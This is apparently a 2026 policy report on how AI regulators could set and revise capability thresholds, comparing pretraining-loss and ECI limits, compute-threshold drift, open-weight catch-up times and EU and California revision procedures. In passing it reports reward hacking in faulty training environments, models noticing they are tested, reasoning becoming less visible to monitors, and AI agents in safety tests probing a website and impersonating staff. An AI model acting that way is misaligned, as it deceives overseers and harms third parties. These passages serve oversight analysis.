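OpenAI's figures go back to GPT-3.5 and come from a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now says that the decline became 4 to 10 times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

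The new rate leaves little time to agree on a limit. An unreleased OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that and 0.68 after four months, which puts both between February and March 2027. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports this concern but doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but random error probably doesn't explain why several models in a row improved, especially as they were all tested on the same text. A systematic change is more worrying. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training data, or trained on code that looked more like its own, loss on this test would fall faster than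 loss on text in general.

GPT-4o's new tokenizer could also have distorted the trend if OpenAI did not correct for it. It has a larger vocabulary and usually produces fewer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer for this code, the loss per token would rise by about 0.045 with no change in compression. That is two years' progress at the old rate, so the new tokenizer may have hidden some improvement during the flat stretch before 2026. Correcting for this would make the acceleration smaller, but the decline after February would be just as steep unless the tokenizer changed again.

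Anthropic's curve provides a partial check because it comes from different text. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and the result depends heavily on which models one includes. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. If one counts Anthropic's best internal model, loss fell by another 0.025 by November, to 0.225, about twice the earlier rate. Among released models, it fell only about half as much, to 0.237 in Fable 5.2. METR still found a sharp break in OpenAI's curve when it left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

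Over the longer period from mid-2024 to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 to 0.732 and Anthropic's from 0.279 to 0.225, a decline of 19% in each case. These percentages are comparable even if the companies measured loss in different units, provided that each kept its own unit unchanged. The similar declines make it unlikely that OpenAI's whole improvement is an artefact of its test, even if the sudden break partly is. But a limit written as a percentage fall would favour companies that already had a good model in the starting year.

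### Capability that loss misses

Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years later and is far more capable. OpenAI got most of that improvement in capability from post-training, above all from reasoning training. A regulator who tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress.

This is the first of Kaplan's three objections to a limit on loss, and it uses OpenAI's own figures. The last column of the table shows AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

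| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much stronger. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

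Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model closely, but a model shouldn't be exempted just because its loss is high. For instance, a small model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions might predict an ordinary codebase badly and still solve difficult problems.

Loss and the ECI have also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace in late 2025,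 which would make sense if Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later.

In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers offer a hypothesis for why a sharp fall in loss need not make the indexes rise faster. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but most benchmarks let it write many tokens before it answers, and models differ in how well they use those tokens. Techkoll reports METR's view that OpenAI's models have relied on single-token prediction and on the use of many tokens in different proportions over time. One way to test the hypothesis would be to make models answer at once, without written reasoning. If it is right, scores on such a test should have begun rising faster in 2026, as loss began falling faster.

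Lower loss does not even guarantee that a model's first choice of token is right more often. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 60%. Its first choice is always right and its loss is 0.51. A second model gives the correct token 99% nine times out of ten and 5% the tenth time. Its loss is lower, at 0.31, but its first choice is wrong on a tenth of the tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a less accurate model can have better perplexity if it is more confident. For an agent that has to get hundreds of steps right, those errors could matter more than the average loss.

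### How companies might respond to a limit

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could raise their reported loss with almost no downside, since customers never see it and the final product need not get worse. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that last stage, or train towards a somewhat different goal, and recover the lost ability later through reinforcement learning. It could also leave a mismatch between its training data and the format of the test uncorrected.

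This can all happen without deliberate cheating, because once a lower loss brings a company closer to a limit, its engineers have less reason to choose the method that lowers loss most. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. That may be true of a company acting in good faith, but both agreed that a company could deliberately raise its model's loss on a given dataset.

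The third objection concerns safety. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining beyond some point, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models. They might even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek points instead of doing the task. Some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

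As evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores for four recent models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores are better, and models with larger pretrained bases scored lower: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so it suggests that stronger pretraining helps but not that more reinforcement learning does harm. A better test would give the same small model different amounts of reinforcement learning and score each version.

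OpenAI has a reason to worry about pretraining instead, because as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. There is not enough public evidence to compare the risks of the two kinds of training, and a limit on only one would push companies towards the other before anyone knew which was riskier.

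Stein-Perlman adds that companies waiting at a limit would keep finding better methods. When the limit rose, or when one company ignored it, they could use all those improvements at once. A loss limit restricts the trained model but doesn't slow the fall in the compute needed to train it.

### Would a limit on the ECI drift less?

The two companies disagree less than this argument suggests. Pachocki always meant to combine perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, such as the ECI, along with tests of whether the model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on research done by AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

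An ECI limit would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 correctly, and it would reflect gains from better algorithms, distillation and reasoning training without anyone having to add up their compute. Kaplan argues that it is also harder to manipulate, because a company that wants a lower score must either make its product worse or lie about the result.

That argument is weaker for models used only inside a company, because there are no customers to disappoint. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on AECI in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. A company could test such a model with poor tools or too little time, report the low score, and still give its own researchers the better setup. The published AECI scores already mix setups, since Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one.

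The ECI is also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about as wide as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's unreleased model, so a limit set between two such models might not separate them reliably. The size of a point also depends on the statistical model behind the index, as *General capability and capabilities generally* explains. Developers write new benchmarks with current models in mind, so the same flaw in the tests could cause an apparent change of pace in two indexes.

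An ECI limit would also go out of date in ways that a loss limit would not. If a rule fixed the list of benchmarks, they would all eventually saturate and the index would stop rising. If Epoch AI kept adding harder benchmarks, it would have to refit the scale, and a limit of 185 could then mean a different level of capability from the one companies had agreed to. A text for measuring loss lasts longer, provided it stays secret, because even the best models are still far from predicting it perfectly.

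A company can check a model's loss during pretraining and stop there, but it can learn the ECI score only once the system is complete. By then someone could steal the model, or the company could use it to help develop its successor. If reinforcement learning keeps producing large gains, an ECI limit would probably stay closer to real capability than a loss limit, but it would require outside testers with access to internal models, and they would have much less warning.

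## What monitoring would show that a threshold has gone stale?

California's frontier AI law had been in force for eleven months when Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the law's threshold. To notice such a gap sooner, a regulator needs to give models on both sides of the threshold the same fixed test of dangerous capability, called a reference test. For cyberattacks, it could use AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. A model might pass if it completes the whole attack at least once in ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

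Test results, compute totals, release dates and incident reports give six indicators. In the table, a dangerous model is one that passes the reference test. A leading indicator can change before the threshold starts to miss dangerous models, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. The warning values are proposals and do not come from any law. Several depend on how long a regulator takes to respond, because a warning helps only if it leaves time to act.

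| Indicator | Calculation | Data needed | Proposed warning value | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest dangerous model | Lowest training compute of any model that passes | Test results and compute totals | Less than ten times the threshold | Leading |
| Errors in both directions | Share of dangerous models that are above the threshold; share of models above the threshold that are dangerous | The same, for models on both sides | Below 90%; below 25% | Lagging |
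| Link between compute and capability | Typical error in predicting capability from the logarithm of compute, converted into compute | Capability scores and compute totals | More than a factor of 3 | Leading |
| Delay before open-weight models, and models on one consumer GPU, catch up | Release date minus the date when a closed model first did as well | Test results and release dates | Shorter than the time between reviews of the rule | Leading |
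| Headroom in the tests | Time until the best model reaches 95% at the current pace | Test results | Shorter than the time needed to build a harder test | Leading |
| Incidents with uncovered models | Number of serious incidents involving models below the threshold | Incident reports and compute totals | One | Lagging |

### A worked audit

Suppose that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes effect and a regulator tests ten models. The four above the threshold pass and the six below it fail, so the threshold sorts them perfectly. Two years later, the regulator tests the 15 then-leading models. All the figures are invented.

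| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold that pass | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Models below the threshold that pass | 0 of 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Share of dangerous models above the threshold | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Share of models above the threshold that are dangerous | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Training compute of the cheapest model that passes | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

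The threshold now misses three dangerous models and catches one harmless one. The lowest compute of any passing model has fallen by a factor of 16.7 in two years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, it dropped below 10^26 FLOP six months after the rule took effect, so the regulator learned of the problem a year and a half late.

There was a sign of this on the first day, despite the perfect result. The dangerous model trained with the least compute used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, only twice the threshold. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, any passing model within ten times the threshold will be matched within a year by a model below it, which is the reason for the proposed warning value. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP after the second audit would catch all seven dangerous models, but if the compute needed falls fourfold a year, a new one would fall below the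 threshold in about seven weeks.

The lowest figure in a set is sensitive to flukes. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the regulator tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 87%, so the indicator can fall just because the regulator tested more models. The regulator should therefore retest any new record-holder before acting. A distilled model can also set a record with very little compute of its own. Keeping separate records with and without distilled models would show whether training from scratch had also come to need less compute.

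The two shares are more informative than the overall proportion of models on the correct side of the threshold. In the second audit that proportion is 11 of 15, or 73%. If the regulator added 50 small, harmless models to the list, the proportion would rise to 94%, but the threshold would still miss the same three dangerous models and neither share would change.

The share of dangerous models that a threshold catches can change if the regulator counts original training runs instead of releases. If four of seven dangerous models were above the threshold, it would catch four in seven when counting by release. If those four shared one training run and the other three came from separate runs, it would catch only one in four when counting by run.

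### How much can a clean sample prove?

A regulator can test every frontier model, but not every model below a threshold. Suppose it picks 30 of those at random and none passes. If the true share of dangerous models is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^30

If 9.5% of the models below the threshold were dangerous, there would be a 5% chance that thirty tests all came back clean. Thirty clean tests therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that nearly one model in ten is dangerous. If there were 200 models below the threshold, as many as 17 could be dangerous.

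The result is weaker still if the test misses some dangerous models. If poor elicitation means the test detects only 60% of them, the true share could be about 16%.

Cutting the upper limit from nearly 10% to 1% would take about 300 clean tests. The main obstacles are that testers would need staff to set up hundreds of models properly, and developers of closed models would have to switch off the safeguards that block hacking. Money is a smaller obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length attempt on a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. At that price, ten attempts with each of 300 models would cost about $138,000.

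The regulator could instead pick the models most likely to pass, such as recent ones with high scores on general benchmarks. This would find a dangerous model sooner. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, 30 randomly chosen models have just a 26% chance of including one. But a hand-picked sample can't show how common dangerous models are among the rest, so a regulator that wants both answers has to split its testing budget between hand-picked and random samples.

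### Does capability still follow compute?

A compute threshold can sort models correctly only if those with more compute are generally more capable. To check this, a regulator can take the models released in one year and fit a straight line:

S = a + b · log10(F)

When a line is fitted to models' scores on a capability measure such as the ECI, plotted against the logarithm of training compute, its slope b is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute. If s is the typical distance between a model's score and the line, s/b expresses that distance in powers of ten of compute. If b were 9 points and s were 4.5 (invented values), s/b would be half a power of ten, or about a factor of 3. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could then easily be as capable as a typical model trained with 10^26, and a threshold at 10^26 would separate them for no good reason.

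Judging a model's capability by its training compute can produce large errors. R1 took about a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, but it scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index and Llama scores 127.7. Their uncertainty ranges do not overlap. R1 is the newer model, so better methods explain some of the difference.

The choice of models can distort this indicator in either direction. Compute has grown and methods have improved over time, so a sample spanning ten years will show a strong link between compute and capability even if compute is a weak predictor of capability among this year's models. A sample of only the largest models can hide a real link because their compute totals are too similar.

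The indicator is hardly usable for closed models at present. Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models changed by a factor of four after Anthropic's disclosure. An error that large in compute would exceed the warning value even if true compute predicted capability perfectly. The regulator therefore needs the companies' own compute totals.

### How soon do other models catch up?

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can monitor users and withdraw access. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. AISI describes the delay as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare. Regulators have the same time to adjust a rule that covers only frontier models.

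*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the delay as the new model's release date minus the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high. Outsiders can measure it because it doesn't require compute totals.

Several groups estimate how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates of the lag overall and in hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall capability. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

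| Capability | Tester and date | Catching up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| General | CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Hacking | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
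| General | Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming GPU | 6–12 months |

All the delays for open-weight models are shorter than the year between California's reviews of its definitions, so this indicator has already reached its proposed warning value.

The last row is the oldest and the least certain. It concerns graphics cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. The figure covers only running a model, not training one. But if the same delay applied to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would run on a single gaming card by April 2027 at the latest. Chip export rules and monitoring of large data centres would then do little to stop someone from using it.

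The choice of tests can change the measured delay by several months. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, put the delay at eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found the same pattern, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A regulator should therefore rely mainly on private tests, which are harder to train for.

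Small errors in the scores can also greatly change the estimated delay between closed and open models. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 145.3 on the ECI in July 2025, 3.3 months after OpenAI's o3 became the first closed model to score that high. But the error range for the Qwen score is 142.0 to 147.8. At the low end, the first closed model to match it would be o1, and the delay would be 7.2 months. At the high end, it would be o3-pro, and the delay would be a month and a half.

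The gap is short on every measure, but errors of that size make it hard to tell whether it is still closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. But Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 a few months later was 6–7 months, and its average for general capability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already put the general gap at four to eight months, using outside data.

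The definition is also backward-looking. According to Epoch AI, open models were four months, or 8 ECI points, behind on average, which means they had reached the level the frontier was at four months before. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace open models would need about seven months to reach the frontier's current level. The two figures differ because the frontier had just moved unusually fast. For the same reason, AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

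There is now a partial answer from a result on the reference test. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, planned to release the model's weights later that month. The first model to complete the range, Mythos Preview, did so in April, so by this measure the delay was about three months.

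Kimi K3 was much further behind on average, reaching step 17 of 32 against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of writing attack software, those models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. But an attacker with the model's weights can keep trying, so for a threshold meant to prevent a fixed level of harm, the date of the first success is more relevant than the average score, provided that a second round of tests confirms the success. A regulator that tracks average scores would conclude that Kimi K3 was well short of danger.

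### How much room is left in the tests?

All the indicators so far depend on tests where models' scores still differ meaningfully. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and the best model, Mythos Preview, scored 57%. Someone who measured the delay by the mathematics test would conclude that open models had caught up completely, only because the test had saturated.

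Headroom is easiest to interpret as time. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench. Reaching 95% would require the odds of success to rise about fourteenfold, from about 1.3:1 to 19:1. That is about 460 points on CAISI's capability scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI considers similar to GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 800 on that scale, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 1,260. The frontier had therefore moved 460 points in about eight months, and at that pace one would have expected ExploitBench scores to reach 95% in about eight more months.

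ExploitBench reached its maximum score sooner than estimated, when GPT-6 Astra, which already led the ECI in September, scored 100%. The estimate was rough, since it applied a general scale to a hacking test, and the setups may have differed. But AISI needed five months to build its hardest range, so a regulator that waited until ExploitBench scores were close to 100% would have had no replacement ready.

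According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of whether its models could work independently had saturated, so in its February risk report the company based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Models can score near the maximum on a benchmark and still have room to improve at the skill it measures. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. A regulator can therefore use the headroom left on a benchmark to decide when to replace the test, but not whether to change the threshold.

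### Incidents with uncovered models

A serious incident involving a model below the threshold is the most convincing evidence that the threshold is too high, but waiting for such evidence also allows the most harm. One such incident is enough to justify a review, whatever the other indicators show.

An absence of such incidents is much less informative. California's reporting duty does not apply to uncovered models, so the state could receive no reports about them even if they caused many incidents. Even when the public hears of an incident, as with OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, the model's compute total may be secret. Popular models will also cause more incidents than obscure ones of equal ability because more people use them.

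Monitoring near misses would give earlier warning that a threshold has gone stale. In October, AI agents in another organisation's safety tests probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, so the episode would not be reportable under a law that covers only deaths, injuries and large losses.

Researchers can also demonstrate a harm before criminals attempt it. Software companies often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A regulator gains time by treating such demonstrations as incidents, but it should count them separately from real attacks. Researchers choose what to demonstrate, so the number of demonstrations doesn't show how often attacks happen.

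### Who can see the numbers?

Developers know the training compute of their own models but seldom publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, replies that companies already have the total for each model and could publish it right away. Kaplan's statement shows that a company can disclose something useful without giving exact figures, but a regulator couldn't match the statement to the test results of particular models.

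Disclosure laws add little here because most of their duties start at the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must record their training compute and disclose it on request, but the Act exempts open-source models below the threshold from that duty. Regulators therefore know less about the models below the threshold, which provide the evidence that it has gone stale.

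Open-weight models are a partial exception. Anyone can count their parameters, and if the developer also states the number of training tokens, the 6ND formula gives a fair estimate of the compute used in the main training run. Closed models below the threshold are much harder to monitor.

Unreleased models are even harder to monitor because outsiders cannot test them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

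METR reported its first results as an embedded evaluator in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research, which the company said in August it had not reached. Outsiders with only public data could not have made that judgement with much confidence.

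METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator therefore gets an informed opinion and a description of the gaps, but not the data to check the findings with its own calculation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, which EconoTimes cites, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

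In September Anthropic proposed three measurements that all leading developers could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured the first. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 542 groups and subgroups. Claude then investigated how much of each task AI had done, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

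A rise that steep suggests that training efficiency could soon improve faster, which would make every compute threshold go out of date sooner. However, AI could lead much more of the work without speeding it up by the same amount. The measured share may also change, even if the work has not, if Anthropic replaces the model that does the rating with a newer one.

The oversight figures could supply some of the missing data on near misses. Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system, which reviews completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read roughly the 50 most urgent. If Anthropic published these counts for each model along with the model's compute, a regulator could see whether dangerous behaviour was spreading to models below a threshold.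 A falling count, though, could mean either that the agents had become safer or that the monitors had become worse at catching dangerous behaviour.

Compute allocation has the most obvious connection to thresholds. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts safety at 6% of research compute and research driven by AI at about 12%. But the published figures are percentages for a single week in July, so nobody can work out a model's total training compute from them.

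Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland is mainly concerned with slowing AI development, and the checks have to cover all of a company's chips because otherwise it could move forbidden work to unmonitored ones. A regulator could also use these audits to test its threshold, since auditors who can trace a company's computing jobs could add up the compute used for each model.

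The company would not have to publish exact compute totals. For the two shares in the worked audit, the regulator needs to know only whether each model is above or below the threshold, which an auditor could certify. To track the least compute used to train a dangerous model, the regulator also needs a rough figure. Bands such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be precise enough to show a fourfold yearly decline within a year, and competitors would learn little from them about how the company had trained the model.

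## How can a rule keep up with a drifting metric?

Good monitoring can tell a regulator that a threshold is wrong, but someone still has to change it, and the error grows while they do. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and Δ is the number of years between revisions, a fixed threshold slips by

slip = g^Δ

At g = 6, a threshold that was right when it took effect is too high by a factor of 6 after one year and 36 after two. At g = 3, it is too high by a factor of 27 after three years. To keep the error below a factor of 3, a regulator has to revise the threshold every 12 months at g = 3, every 7 months at g = 6 and every 6 months at g = 10.

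A regulator can also set the threshold low at first, so that it takes longer to go out of date. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. That buffer lasts 25 months at g = 3 and 15 months at g = 6. It also causes more false alarms at the beginning, when the threshold is furthest below the level it is meant to track. Heim and Koessler also want officials to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing.

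### How long revisions take

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act as technology changes. The Commission can adopt a delegated act itself, without waiting for a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time.

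The shortcut has not led to a new threshold. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. By April it still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In December the threshold was still 10^25. That figure dates from late 2023, so after three years it has drifted by a factor of 27 at g = 3 and 216 at g = 6.

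One obstacle is that people disagree about which way to move the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher, to spare local firms. Under the Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which also suggests raising it as the frontier advances. But a threshold of 10^26, which some in the industry requested in 2025, would have exempted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released the following year, so leaving the threshold alone was probably better than raising it that far.

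The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold, but it appears to have published no such designations by December 2026. It has few people to look for candidates. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If about 65 models are now above 10^25 FLOP, that is roughly one person for every two of them, not counting the models below the threshold. The Commission also gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority for 2026.

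California officials review the state's definitions every year, but they can only recommend changes. Their first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, and a California law normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so the threshold of 10^26 will probably stand until at least 2028.

Ordinary legislation can be slower or faster than this. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took eight months. The proposal dates from 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the final text appeared on 24 July 2026 as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

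| Route | Time | Slip at g = 3 | Slip at g = 6 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | 3 years since the figure was chosen | 27 | 216 | Threshold unchanged |
| EU designation under Annex XIII | Case by case | – | – | Apparently none |
| California's review, followed by a bill | 2 years from the law's start to the earliest likely change | 9 | 36 | Threshold unchanged |
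| AI Act, from proposal to publication | About 3 years | 27 | 216 | The threshold of 10^25 |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to publication | 8 months | 2.1 | 3.3 | Other parts of the Act amended |

The EU amended the Act before using the power in Article 51(3), which was meant to make such an amendment unnecessary. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules. A quick procedure helps only if officials have to use it by a deadline, and Article 51(3) doesn't set one.

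### Alternatives to a fixed number

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as the best on the market. The developer could be a company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI and has many business customers, or a startup that has spent $50 million in total and has hardly any customers.

| Rule | Large company | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
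| Fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed |
| 10^26 in January 2026, falling threefold a year | Missed until June 2027 | Missed until June 2027 |
| 10^26 in January 2026, falling sixfold a year | Just covered | Just covered |
| One-tenth of the largest training run so far | Missed | Missed |
| Top 5% on current capability benchmarks | Covered | Covered, if someone tests it |
| Either 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users | Covered | Missed until it grows |
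| Developer spends over $500 million a year on AI | Covered | Missed |
| Direct test of dangerous capability | Covered if it passes | Covered if it passes |

A scheduled reduction has a political advantage because the threshold falls unless someone persuades officials to stop it, whereas the chip limits rose under pressure from manufacturers. But the schedule depends on an estimate of g. If the estimate is 3 and the true figure is 10, the threshold is too high by a factor of 11 after two years, which is still much better than the factor of 100 for a fixed threshold.

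A threshold that falls too fast would burden people who pose no danger. If it starts at 10^26 operations and falls sixfold a year, it reaches 1.3 × 10^22 after five years, about a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Many university projects would then exceed it. A schedule should therefore expire after a year or two unless officials renew it with a new estimate of g.

Regulators could also express the threshold in effective compute, meaning the compute a model would have needed with the methods of some earlier year. If g is 6, the model in the example has used 2 × 10^25 × 36, or 7.2 × 10^26, effective FLOP by the standards of December 2024. This has the same effect as lowering an ordinary threshold by a factor of 36, except that a regulator could measure the gain separately for each company. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.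 Researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use, outsiders lack the access needed to check the result, and publishing it could reveal how good a company's methods are.

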